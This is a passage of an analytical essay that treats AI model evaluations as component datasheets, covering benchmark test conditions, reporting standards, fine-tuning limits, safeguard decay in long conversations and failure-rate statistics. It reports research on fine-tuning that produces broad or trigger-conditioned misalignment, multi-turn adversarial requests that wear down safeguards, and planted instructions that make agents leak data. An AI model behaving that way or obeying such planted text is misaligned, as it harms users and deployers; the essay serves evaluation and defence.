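The bills also included text that the tester had not written. "What is today's date?" was billed as 12 input tokens with GPT-4o and 1,247 with Grok 4.7, and the surplus was the same on every message. Either the developer or OpenRouter was adding more than a thousand tokens of instructions or other material before each question, and the customer could not read them. An evaluator who reports "no system prompt" can therefore confirm only that they did not send one themselves.

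More sensitive methods compare a host's output, token by token, with that of a trusted copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) describes one and tests it on public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. The scores varied a good deal. A high score shows that the outputs differ, but the buyer still has to find out why, since the cause could be heavy compression or a harmless difference in how the host formats the conversation.

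Moonshot AI has gone further than most developers in trying to hold hosts to a specification. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that many complaints about low scores came from wrong sampling settings. On its own service, the company now enforces a temperature of 1.0 whenever the model reasons before answering. It can't enforce settings on other companies' computers, so it publishes a conformance test. The test first checks that the host applies the required settings, then runs benchmarks that each tend to expose a particular fault. Long mathematical answers, for example, reveal damage from compression. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight AI chips each. Moonshot plans to publish the results, which gives hosts a commercial reason to comply, but it can't force them to.

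### How far the conditions move a score

Even on a single host, the score depends on how the evaluator runs the test. The effects are largest for agents, whose results also depend on the computer they work on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measures the effect of memory and processing power, and Cursor, which makes programming tools, has measured the effect of internet access.

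The table also draws on Epoch AI's figures and on the Azure error, which was an accidental experiment. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 difficult science questions, and tau-bench simulates customer service. In the SWE-bench tests, a model must fix faults in real software, and in Terminal-Bench it must complete tasks by typing commands into a computer.

| Condition | Model and test | Difference in score | Source |
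|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording and temperature | gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond | 74 to 80%, not statistically significant | Epoch AI |
| The line limiting response length | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, one internal evaluation | 3% lower | Anthropic |
| Reasoning effort, high or medium | gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025 | 93.3% or 80% | Willison |
| API used to reach the model | MiniMax's model on tau-bench | 23 points | Epoch AI |
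| Agent software | GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11% and 15% | Epoch AI |
| Memory and processing power | A Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 points | Anthropic |
| Memory, up to five times the baseline | SWE-bench, 227 problems run ten times each | 1.54 points | Anthropic |
| Internet access and the software's edit history | Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% open, 73.0% sealed | Cursor |

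The MiniMax figure comes from MiniMax, which has an interest in persuading customers to use its own API. The other figures vary in quality, and the figures don't all come from a single experiment, so they can't be added together.

Anthropic's resource experiment has the clearest design. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same model with the same agent software under six settings, ranging from a strict limit at that amount to no limit. Up to about three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes, and the score hardly changed because the crashing attempts would generally have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the model began to solve tasks it had failed before, because it could, for example, install large software packages or run tests that needed a lot of memory.

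On one statistical task, some models start by installing the usual Python data-analysis packages. If memory is limited, they crash before writing any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and can work within the limit. A tight resource limit therefore favours models that use few resources, while a loose one favours models that make good use of more. Anthropic recommends stating two numbers for each task: the resources the system guarantees and the level at which it stops the program. It also advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard leads under 3 points until they know that the setups matched.

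When a model has internet access, the score can measure how well it finds existing repairs. The faults in SWE-bench Pro come from real projects, so the repair may already be online or in the project's own history. Cursor found that in 63 per cent of Opus 4.8 Max's correct solutions, the model had looked up the repair instead of working it out. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent when the company blocked both sources, a larger drop than Opus's. The score with both sources available might be more relevant to a deployer whose programmers may search the web, provided that someone else has already solved their problem.

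Agent software may matter less than it did, since Epoch AI found that it had the largest effects on weaker models. On a 2026 Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard discussed by Snorkel AI, GPT-5.5 scored 84.7, 83.1 and 82.2 per cent with three different agents, and the margins of error overlap. All three results are from the top ten, though, and an agent that handled GPT-5.5 badly would not be there. Epoch AI also notes that some agents change the reasoning effort themselves, and that the evaluator can neither see nor correct this. The entry for effort should then read "set by agent", with the agent's version.

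Limits on output length can cut off a model that would have reached the answer. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens to do GPQA Diamond properly, which some hosts don't allow. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 also struggled to stay within its output limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its run, against 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The organizers say a setting that allows longer output might have helped, but they had not switched it on, so the score reflects the model's performance under that limit.

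Evaluators have to name the benchmark as carefully as the model. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench organizers removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and gave agents a flat eight hours per task. They also adopted three-part version numbers. If the first number changes, evaluators have to run the test again; if the second changes, they only have to regrade the saved answers; if only the third changes, the old results still count. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, so two scores on that test may differ because one evaluator left out the broken tasks. The entry should therefore also give the number of tasks run. For two of its earlier models, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of trouble with the test computers.

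The score varies from run to run even when every condition is fixed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) reports differences of 2.2 to 6.0 points between single runs on SWE-bench Verified.

An engineer can often convert a transistor's figure from one condition to another because the datasheet's graphs show how gain changes with current and temperature. Nobody has such graphs for AI models. Extra memory raised scores by 6 points on one coding test and 1.54 points on another, and the effect also varied between Claude models. A reader who knows that two scores come from different setups therefore can't correct for the difference, and has to either rerun the test or not compare the scores.

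### Reporting standards

Several groups have tried to settle what an evaluation report should contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) is a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting, and is meant to give outsiders enough information to judge whether a test was sound. It covers only that field so far.

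In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmarks in general. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists the guide's three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The guide is voluntary and is for developers, deployers and outside evaluators.

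NAAIMES, a network of ten members including the US, the UK, Japan and the EU, built on the draft in July. Its *Best Practice* (2026) asks evaluators to write down a protocol that covers which questions they use, how they format prompts, how they query the model and how they score the answers. They should score every model in a comparison the same way, but they need not use the same prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. To find out what each model can do at its best, they have to adapt them. If evaluators improve a prompt along the way, NAAIMES asks them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

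Because prompts may be adapted, a score can come either from identical settings for all models or from the best settings found for each, and the two kinds look the same in a report. A deployer who will write one ordinary prompt without tuning it can expect a lower score than the second kind, so the datasheet has to specify which kind it reports. NAAIMES also leaves tests of agents to other documents, including NIST's draft, although the setup matters most for agents.

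*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary format for results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious system that collects published scores in one database and traces each to the exact part of the benchmark it came from. For example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is accuracy on one section of a version called MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis.

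Reuel and colleagues used the database, which holds over 100,000 results for 5,816 models, to see how much evaluators disclose. In 96.5 per cent of cases, at least one basic setting, such as temperature or the token limit, was missing. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a result, the outside evaluators had filled in 16.6 per cent of these settings and the developers none. The database may have lost some settings that the original reports contained, so developers may have disclosed more than this comparison suggests, but a reader still won't find those settings in the database.

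Only 1.8 per cent of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. When several organizations reported on the same measure, their scores diverged by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold about half the time. Because the settings are missing, nobody can tell whether one organization made an error or they ran different tests.

These standards mostly call for evaluators to disclose their test conditions. Component makers also share a default, generally measuring at 25 °C unless they state otherwise, so an engineer can easily compare transistors from different makers. A few agreed settings for common benchmarks would make models easier to compare too. The settings would not have to match real use, just as 25 °C is a useful reference even though transistors don't stay at that temperature in a circuit.

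### A specimen entry

Test conditions take up little space, as Moonshot's reference score for hosts shows. The score is 98.4 per cent on AIME 2025, averaged over 32 runs on the company's own service, with a temperature of 1.0, a second sampling setting of 0.95 and a limit of 98,304 tokens. Moonshot does not give a date, the numerical precision or the exact version of the model with the score. The entry below, for an invented model and an invented coding test, includes all three.

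| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Characteristic | Tasks solved at the first attempt |
| Minimum / typical / maximum | — / 62% / — |
| Runs | Five complete runs; lowest 59%, highest 65% |
| Benchmark | Example Coding Test 2.1.0, all 400 tasks |
| Model | Example-1, version of 3 November 2026 |
| Host and precision | Developer's own API; 8-bit weights |
| Test dates | 10 to 14 November 2026 |
| System prompt | Full text attached; same prompt for every model compared |
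| Hidden text | None added by host; the message "Name a colour" costs 9 input tokens |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0; top-p 0.95 |
| Reasoning effort and length | High; at most 128,000 output tokens per reply |
| Agent and tools | Example Agent 3.2; command line only |
| Computer | 4 GB of memory guaranteed per task, stopped at 12 GB; 2 processor cores; 8 hours |
| Network | Package server only; edit history removed |
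| Safety filters | As sold; a blocked request counts as a failure (6 of 2,000 attempts) |
| Host errors | Up to three retries, then a failure (2 of 2,000 attempts) |
| Tested by | Developer; no outside repetition |
| Not tested | Other hosts, medium or low effort, instructions in languages other than English |

The dashes mean the same as in onsemi's tables. The developer reports 62 per cent as typical and promises no minimum. The lowest score in five runs is only an observation, since a sixth run could score lower.

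A deployer can reproduce most of these lines, including the prompt, the sampling settings, the agent and the computer. The token count is a quick check for added text, since a bill for 90 tokens instead of 9 would mean that somebody had put text in front of the message. The check is incomplete, because Parikh found five models that could give the current date without any charge for text that might have contained it. The deployer has to take the host's word for the weights and the precision. A fingerprint test might catch a different model but could easily miss a change from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, so a deployer that cares about precision has to get the host to commit to it in writing.

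The entry describes the version of 3 November and stops being evidence about the product once the developer replaces that version. The developer also needs to rerun the test after changing the agent, the filters or the system prompt, even if the model's name and weights stay the same. If version 2.2.0 of the test only corrects the grading, the developer can regrade the 2,000 attempts, provided it saved them.

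## Setting maximum limits

Many 2N3904 transistors would probably survive more than their rated 40 V between collector and emitter. Because manufacturing varies, parts of the same type fail at somewhat different stresses, so the manufacturer sets the maximum rating some margin below the lowest of these. In *Electrical Overstress*, a set of slides for engineers, Welsher notes that manufacturers publish the rating but not the stresses at which parts fail.

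The rating warns the user and also helps to settle who is to blame when a part fails. If the part failed within its ratings, either it was defective or a rating was too high, and the manufacturer is responsible either way. If it failed above its ratings, the user probably overstressed it.

### How manufacturers choose the number

The Industry Council on ESD Target Levels' *Understanding Electrical Overstress* (2016), a white paper from a group of chip makers and their customers, describes two ways to set a maximum rating. A manufacturer may pick a very cautious value that has no basis in the part's physical properties, or calculate one from detailed knowledge of the circuit and the production process. The two values look the same on a datasheet, but exceeding them carries different risks. Above a cautious rating is a wide band in which a part seldom fails at once but may suffer latent damage,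 so that it keeps working but may fail early. A well-informed rating nearly eliminates that band, so a small excess is more likely to destroy the part.

| Stress on the part | What the user can expect |
|---|---|
| Within the operating limits | Works as specified for its normal life |
| Between the operating limits and the absolute maximum | May not work as specified; long use may shorten its life |
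| A little above the absolute maximum | May suffer latent damage, with an unpredictable loss of life |
| Far above the absolute maximum | Likely to fail at once |

How long a part can survive beyond its maximum rating depends on what causes the damage. According to Analog Devices, a very small reverse current can damage a transistor's base-emitter junction within microseconds. In the 2N3904, that junction is limited to 6 V, compared with 40 V from collector to emitter. Overheating is slower, so a part can often survive a short pulse of power that would destroy it if it continued. The US military's specification for semiconductor devices, *MIL-PRF-19500P*, therefore treats the current and power ratings for pulses as a function of time. Most datasheets print a single value with no duration, and according to the ESD Association's *What's the Trouble with AMRs?* (2020), that value applies to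 even the briefest spike unless the datasheet makes an exception.

### How seriously makers and buyers take it

In 2019 an industry working group surveyed about 18 semiconductor manufacturers and 61 of their customers. The ESD Association's *Those Semiconductor Datasheet Absolute Maximum Ratings (AMR) are Critical* (2020) reports that in 97 per cent of the manufacturers' responses, they expected any violation of an electrical maximum, however short, to put reliability at risk. Some companies must have answered more than once, because 18 answers can't produce 97 per cent. Nearly half of the manufacturer respondents would consider the warranty void if they knew of a violation, but often they don't know. Customers return badly burnt parts that have clearly been far above their ratings, and usually nobody finds out how it happened.

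Half of the customers believed a user must never exceed a maximum because doing so would cause physical damage. Another third saw it as the point beyond which reliability may suffer. The remaining 13 per cent, or about eight companies, took the ratings more loosely. These appear to be the five that believed the ratings were standardized limits, with more room above them in some products than in others, and the three that called them guidelines. Some customers deliberately exceed a maximum for moments they believe are too short to do harm, but they can't check this because they can't see latent damage.

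The five were wrong about standardization, because no industry standard specifies how to determine or report an electrical maximum, and methods can vary greatly even within one company. Manufacturers rarely test parts beyond their ratings because they see no return on the expense. The rule against exceeding a maximum is therefore much firmer than the method for setting it. In *What's the big deal about ABSOLUTE MAXIMUM RATINGS?*, Ardizzoni says no to an engineer who wanted to exceed just one rating slightly, and advises staying well away from all of them.

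An AI developer could likewise publish a cautious limit without knowing exactly where harm begins. But it would first have to choose a quantity to limit, which is harder for an AI system than for a transistor.

### What a usable limit needs

Datasheets mix limits with much other information. *BoardSafety* (Yang, Wang and Liu, 2026) collects 490 rules from 30 manufacturers' documents on 53 development boards, the small ready-made computers on which engineers try out designs. It separates limits that a user can violate from descriptions of the product, properties of points inside the circuit, and procedures. It stores each numerical limit as a quantity, an operator such as "at most", a value and a unit, so that a program can compare it with a proposed operation. For example, a 9 V supply is within the 6 to 16 V range of one Arduino board but well over the 5.5 V maximum of another.

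Yang and colleagues also graded how explicit the evidence for each rule was. Some documents give both a constraint and its number, and some give only the constraint. In other cases, the reader has to infer how exceeding a stated limit would cause damage, or infer both the limit and the damage. Of the 490 rules, 304 were limits that a user could violate and that the documents stated directly.

This work and the practice of component makers suggest four requirements for a usable limit. The user must be able to measure and control the quantity. The limit needs a value and a unit. Harm must increase beyond that value, or the limit is arbitrary. Somebody must also know how the harm occurs, because otherwise nobody can tell whether briefly exceeding the limit matters or what else has to stay fixed.

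The 40 V rating passes easily, since a designer can measure the voltage and limit it with a regulator. Current gain fails because the user can't control it. The junction temperature limit passes only because onsemi converts it into a power rating, since few users can measure the temperature inside a transistor directly. Developers would often need to make a similar conversion. For example, they could replace "Do not let the model become unreliable", which names no quantity, with a cap on the number of messages in a conversation.

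A maximum limit does not have to be a number. For example, a ban on connecting a battery backwards can be checked without a numerical scale, because there are only two ways to connect the battery.

The form of a limit matters because a person or a program has to apply it. When Yang and colleagues gave six small open-weight models a board, its rules and a proposed operation, the best model, Gemma-3-12B, judged 69 per cent of cases correctly. Answering "unsafe" every time would have scored 48 per cent. Gemma-3-12B also recognized only 8 of the 41 cases in which a necessary quantity was missing. Much stronger models exist, but comparing 9 V with 5.5 V doesn't require a language model. If a developer writes its limits as quantities and values, a few lines of ordinary software can check them.

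### Six candidates

The table applies the four requirements to six limits that a model datasheet might contain. A stress limit protects the model from lasting change, as a voltage rating protects a transistor. An interface limit is the most a service accepts. A policy limit is somebody's decision about which risks to other people or property are acceptable.

| Candidate | Can the user measure and control it? | Value | What happens beyond it | Is the mechanism known? | Kind |
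|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Yes: examples, passes through the data, size of each adjustment | No number that fits all models | Conduct may change lastingly in that copy | Partly | Stress limit |
| Conversation length | Yes: messages or tokens | No number that fits all models and topics | Safeguards may weaken in that conversation | Partly | Operating condition |
| Input length | Yes: tokens | Set by developer or host | The service rejects or cuts the text | Yes | Interface limit |
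| Permissions and tools | Yes: access rights, spending caps | Deployer's choice | The worst possible loss grows | Yes | Policy limit |
| Unattended running time | Yes: hours or actions | Deployer's choice | More mistakes before anyone looks | Partly | Policy limit |
| Forbidden uses | No scale for a purpose | A list, not a number | Depends on the use | Varies | Policy limit |

Only further training is a stress limit in the full sense. Conversation length comes closest among the others, but its effects on the model end with the conversation, so it belongs with the recommended operating conditions.

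### Further training as permanent damage

A deployer can often fine-tune a finished model, changing its weights by training it further on the deployer's own examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour could make it behave badly much more widely, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case. The researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, without warning the user, when asked for programming help. Afterwards the model also praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

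A change to a model's weights resembles damage to an overstressed part because it persists. Restarting the program or opening a new conversation does not undo it, and everyone who uses that copy of the weights gets the altered model.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, with the effect concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion weights. Models generally learned the task before their wider conduct deteriorated, so in most cases stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90 per cent of the performance on the task. That stopping point is the nearest thing to a maximum rating for training, since harm grows beyond it. But the deployer has to find it for each model and set of examples by testing copies saved during training, whereas the buyer of a 2N3904 transistor can read its breakdown voltage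 on the datasheet.

Findings differ on how lasting the damage is. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested many combinations of harmful and then corrective training, and found that little misalignment remained after most kinds of correction. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of good examples at first seemed to repair a model almost immediately. Once the researchers had evened out superficial differences between the good and bad examples, they could move the model repeatedly between its damaged and repaired states. They concluded that findings about permanence may depend heavily on minor features of the training data. A developer therefore shouldn't promise, based on one experiment, that the damage is permanent or easy to reverse.

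Dubiński and colleagues' results are more worrying for anyone who tests a repaired model. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of ordinary, helpful chat. In each of three training runs, they asked the model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. After 10,000 examples, it gave almost no misaligned answers. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 0.41 per cent, about ten times the rate without that prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

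That is a low rate, and it came mostly from two of the eight questions. The gap was much larger when the training set mixed insecure code with good examples. With 20 per cent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time under the coding prompt and less than 0.4 per cent of the time without it. In another experiment, 20 per cent of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model's answers were misaligned 8.7 per cent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and never when the user was bored on a road trip.

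This is much like latent damage, because the model passes the usual inspection and the fault appears later under particular conditions. An inspector who knows what was in the training data can add test prompts that resemble it, but a deployer who bought the fine-tuned model from someone else may not know what the data contained.

More bad data didn't always cause more harm, either. Under the coding prompt, the average rate of misaligned answers rose with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. The differences were too large to be due to chance. A datasheet therefore can't give a safe percentage of bad examples the way onsemi gives a safe voltage.

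It could set a limit without a number, like the ban on reversing a battery, by stating that the published figures apply only to the weights as released and that any further training requires new tests. Anyone with the files of a downloadable model can check whether the weights have changed by comparing them with the originals, but the developer can't prevent further training. The developer of a hosted model can, because customers have to use its training service. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, so OpenAI could have refused the data or limited the number of passes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends that companies offering such services let customers test intermediate copies and give them tools for monitoring the model's behavior.

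A burnt transistor can't be restored, but fine-tuning normally leaves a model's original weights intact, so a deployer that notices damage can delete the damaged copy and start again.

### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

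OpenAI did not specify a number of messages. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured how such a decline develops. They had one copy of a model play a user who kept pursuing a harmful request, either for medical advice that should come from a professional or for dangerous information about building weapons. Another copy replied, and a separate program, Llama Guard, labelled each reply safe or unsafe. The table gives the share of safe replies.

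| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came within the first six replies, so there is no long safe range after which to set a limit. A maximum of 50 replies would take effect far too late, and a maximum of two would make the product useless for most purposes.

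These results cover three fairly small models, two requests and a user who never gives up, so they don't indicate how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The labels also come from a single program, whose judgments may have changed as the conversation became more hostile. Salmani and Lewis don't attribute the decline to length alone, since repetition, the user's earlier messages and the model's earlier concessions accumulate together. They found that the simulated user's messages tended to become safer while the replies became less safe. Increasingly blatant requests therefore can't fully explain the decline, although a mild follow-up question may still pursue a harmful aim.

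OpenAI has since reported improvements to ChatGPT. In October 2025, its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that its latest models stayed over 95 per cent reliable in a new set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which OpenAI published the following May, reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others, but it doesn't give the rates before and after. A 50 per cent improvement could be a rise from 60 to 90 per cent or from 10 to 15 per cent, and only the first would reassure a deployer. OpenAI still calls the problem a difficult, long-term challenge.

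How far a model drifts from its usual persona can depend on the topic of a conversation as well as its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of Qwen 3 32B in conversations of up to 15 turns, with GPT-5 playing the user. The model stayed close to its usual assistant persona when the subject was coding or writing, but moved far from it when the user talked through emotional troubles or discussed whether AI is self-aware. However, *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models on long programming sessions and found substantial drift in some, mostly in their tone and how they described themselves. The main comparison used a transcript that the models hadn't produced themselves, so they may drift more or less in their own sessions.

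A cap on conversation length would be easy to enforce, because a deployer can count messages and end a conversation at any number. Choosing the number is harder. Instead of setting a maximum, a developer could report safe-response rates at the first, tenth and fiftieth reply for several topics, and state the longest conversation for which it stands by those rates. That length would be a recommended operating condition, which a deployer could use to set its own cap.

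When a cap forces a user to start a new conversation, it removes earlier text that may have been weakening the safeguards, but it also removes earlier signs that the user is in danger. OpenAI now has a model write short safety summaries in rare, high-risk cases so that ChatGPT can take account of such signs in later conversations. *ContextEcho* found that compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary, didn't reliably reset the drift, while a one-off anchor intended to restore the assistant's usual manner largely did.

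### When somebody else bears the harm

Answering a request doesn't change a model's weights. They are the same after an input that was far too long, a night of unsupervised work or a successful attempt to extract weapons advice. Some products save notes from one conversation for use in the next, and a bad note can cause problems for a long time, but the deployer can delete it without changing the model.

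The harm therefore falls on the user, the deployer's business or a stranger, which weakens the incentive to obey the limit. If a company's support agent gives a customer dangerous advice, the model still works afterwards, and the company may not hear what happened to the customer for months.

**Input length** harms least. Every service accepts a maximum number of tokens, the deployer can count them before sending a request, and the next request works normally whatever happened to the last one. The datasheet still has to state whether the service rejects an excessive input or cuts it. If a host silently drops the beginning, the deployer's own instructions may go with it. (Answers may get worse well before the maximum, which is a reason for derating.)

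**Permissions and tools** meet the requirements surprisingly well. A deployer can give an agent read-only access to a database, or a card with a $50 limit. An agent with read-only access can't delete records, and each added permission increases the worst possible loss. The developer can't set the limits, since it doesn't know what the deployer's records are worth. A model datasheet can list the permissions under which the developer tested the model, while the deployer decides how much loss to accept.

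Some of these limits would have to depend on each other, as they do in electronics. Analog Devices gives the example of an amplifier whose input may not go more than 0.3 V outside its supply voltages. An 8 V input is acceptable when the supply is at 10 V, but breaks the limit if it arrives before the supply is on. A deployer could similarly allow an agent to send email only until it reads anything from outside the company. An incoming message or web page may contain instructions planted to make the agent leak data, and the agent can't leak it by email if it can no longer send any. Either permission might look harmless alone, so the datasheet has to cover the combination and the order in which the agent uses them.

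**Unattended running time** matters because mistakes accumulate until someone looks. It is not a stress either, since a model doesn't wear out. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of a serious mistake in each hour, independently of the other hours. The chance of at least one mistake in *n* hours is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 8 per cent over eight hours and 21 per cent over 24. If the agent drifts during a long session, the later hours may be worse and the true figure higher. Hours are also a poor unit for comparing agents, since one may take ten actions in an hour and another a thousand. A limit on the number of actions between human checks would be more useful, with a lower number for agents that can spend money or delete files. The deployer can enforce it by having the software stop and wait for a check.

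Limits on **forbidden uses** can't be expressed as numbers, because purpose has no unit. A developer can ban work on weapons, but a student and a poisoner may ask the same question about a chemical. Even a developer that can block requests will therefore sometimes refuse the student or answer the poisoner. For a downloadable model, whether the ban binds anyone depends on the licence and the law.

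Developers also ban uses for different reasons. A developer may forbid using a model for medical dosing because it gets doses wrong, or because the company doesn't want the liability however accurate the model is. A deployer with good test results could reasonably ask for an exception in the first case, but test results wouldn't help in the second, so a datasheet should give the reason beside each forbidden use.

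## How far test results hold in untested contexts

An engineer can predict fairly well how a transistor will behave at an untested current or temperature, but has no comparable method for a model. The usual objection to model datasheets, that transistors are predictable and models are not, is therefore stronger for untested conditions. As a general claim it is a little unfair, because a transistor's behavior also varies with its circumstances, as the 2N3904's gain does with current.

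### Between and beyond the tested points

A transistor's gain depends on current, voltage and temperature, and on very little else in the circuit. Gain changes smoothly with all three. onsemi plots gain at junction temperatures of 25 and 125 °C, so a designer whose circuit runs at 75 °C can estimate the gain by reading between the two curves.

Manufacturers also extrapolate, since they can't wait ten years to find out whether a part lasts ten years. In an accelerated life test, they run parts in an oven so that the parts age faster. Many ageing processes speed up with temperature according to the Arrhenius equation, which gives the acceleration factor:

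AF = exp[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

E is the activation energy of the ageing process, k is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvin. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption for silicon chips, a part ages about 78 times as fast at 125 °C as at 55 °C. A thousand hours in an oven at 125 °C is therefore equivalent to nearly nine years of use at 55 °C. The calculation holds only if parts age in the same way at both temperatures. If the oven is hot enough to break down the plastic case, the test reveals little about use at 55 °C.

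*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers in aviation and nuclear power also assume regular behaviour when they argue that a system is safe: the same inputs produce the same outputs, and the system has not changed since they validated it. Neither assumption reliably holds for a generative model, and its developer may update it without telling the company that built a product on it.

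Interpolation between test results is the first method to fail. A message of 20 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10¹⁰⁰ forms. Most are nonsense, but there are far more sensible ones than anyone could test, and they don't lie along a scale. No request is halfway between asking for a refund and asking for a poem, so a deployer can't use good results on both to predict how a model will handle a third request.

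Small changes can also have large effects, such as the effect of API choice on benchmark scores and of the Python formatting prompt on Dubiński and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4o. Changing one per cent of a prompt may therefore alter a model's behaviour far more than a designer would expect from changing a transistor's voltage by one per cent.

Unlike a transistor in a circuit, a model has some users who deliberately look for its weak points. A person who wants a forbidden answer can reword the request many times and then publish the version that worked, so a prompt that would turn up once in a million ordinary conversations may turn up thousands of times the next day. A model can also sometimes detect that it is being tested, which a transistor can't do.

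In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) gives a further reason against borrowing methods from hardware safety. Hardware parts fail at random, at measured rates, while software failures are systematic, meaning that their causes can be removed only by changing the design. Two transistors sharing a load seldom fail at the same moment, but two copies of a model given the same bad prompt may well fail together, so a spare copy gives little protection.

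Khlaaf considers it infeasible to measure software safety through random failures. But even if a model's failures are systematic, the prompts that trigger them arrive more or less at random in ordinary use. A deployer can therefore speak of a failure rate, but only for a particular stream of prompts.

### What a clean test guarantees

Suppose a tester runs *n* independent trials and none fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5 per cent. For small *p*, this bound is approximately −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*.

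After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent. A product used 100,000 times a day could still fail up to 100 times a day despite a perfect test result. A deployer who wants to rule out more than one failure a day needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in the 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.16 per cent.

A developer would need this kind of calculation before it could put a number in the "maximum" column of a datasheet. The bound assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the grading program misses half of the bad answers, the bound doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. A tester who runs 30 prompts 100 times each has learned a good deal about those prompts but has sampled only 30 of the things users might ask.

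The most demanding assumption is that each kind of request is as likely to appear in the test as in the product. Suppose 1 per cent of customers write in a mixture of two languages, the test contains no such messages, and the model fails on half of them. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.5 per cent, five times the bound, and the product fails at least 500 times a day. More trials of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, but they would lower the calculated bound and make the deployer more confident in a wrong number.

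A component maker can sample at random from a batch because the batch already exists, but nobody can sample next month's conversations. A deployer can draw trials from last month's conversations instead, which is a reasonable substitute if customers and their questions change slowly. It is a poor substitute for testing against people who are trying to break the product, because they adapt to whatever the deployer has fixed.

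A developer with thousands of customers has no single distribution of uses to sample, so it can't guarantee one failure rate for all of them. A deployer with one product can come much closer to having such a distribution. The developer's datasheet can give an observed failure rate and describe the test questions in enough detail for deployers to judge whether their own users ask similar things. Each deployer then has to calculate a bound on the failure rate for its product from its own trials, and start again with new trials when the model changes.

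### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Testing 300,000 prompts to rule out one failure a day is expensive, and testing billions is impractical. The nearest thing to an accelerated life test is a method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic. The paper estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that any one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour, whereas an ordinary test records only whether an answer was good or bad. A query that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 would pass most tests, but its elicitation probability of 0.001 shows how close it came to failing.

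The method turns each probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

The score spreads out very small probabilities so that the most dangerous queries tend to fall on a straight line. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For the highest scores, a result from the statistics of extreme values suggests that

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of *n* queries, they set S to 1/*n* and solved for the score, Q:

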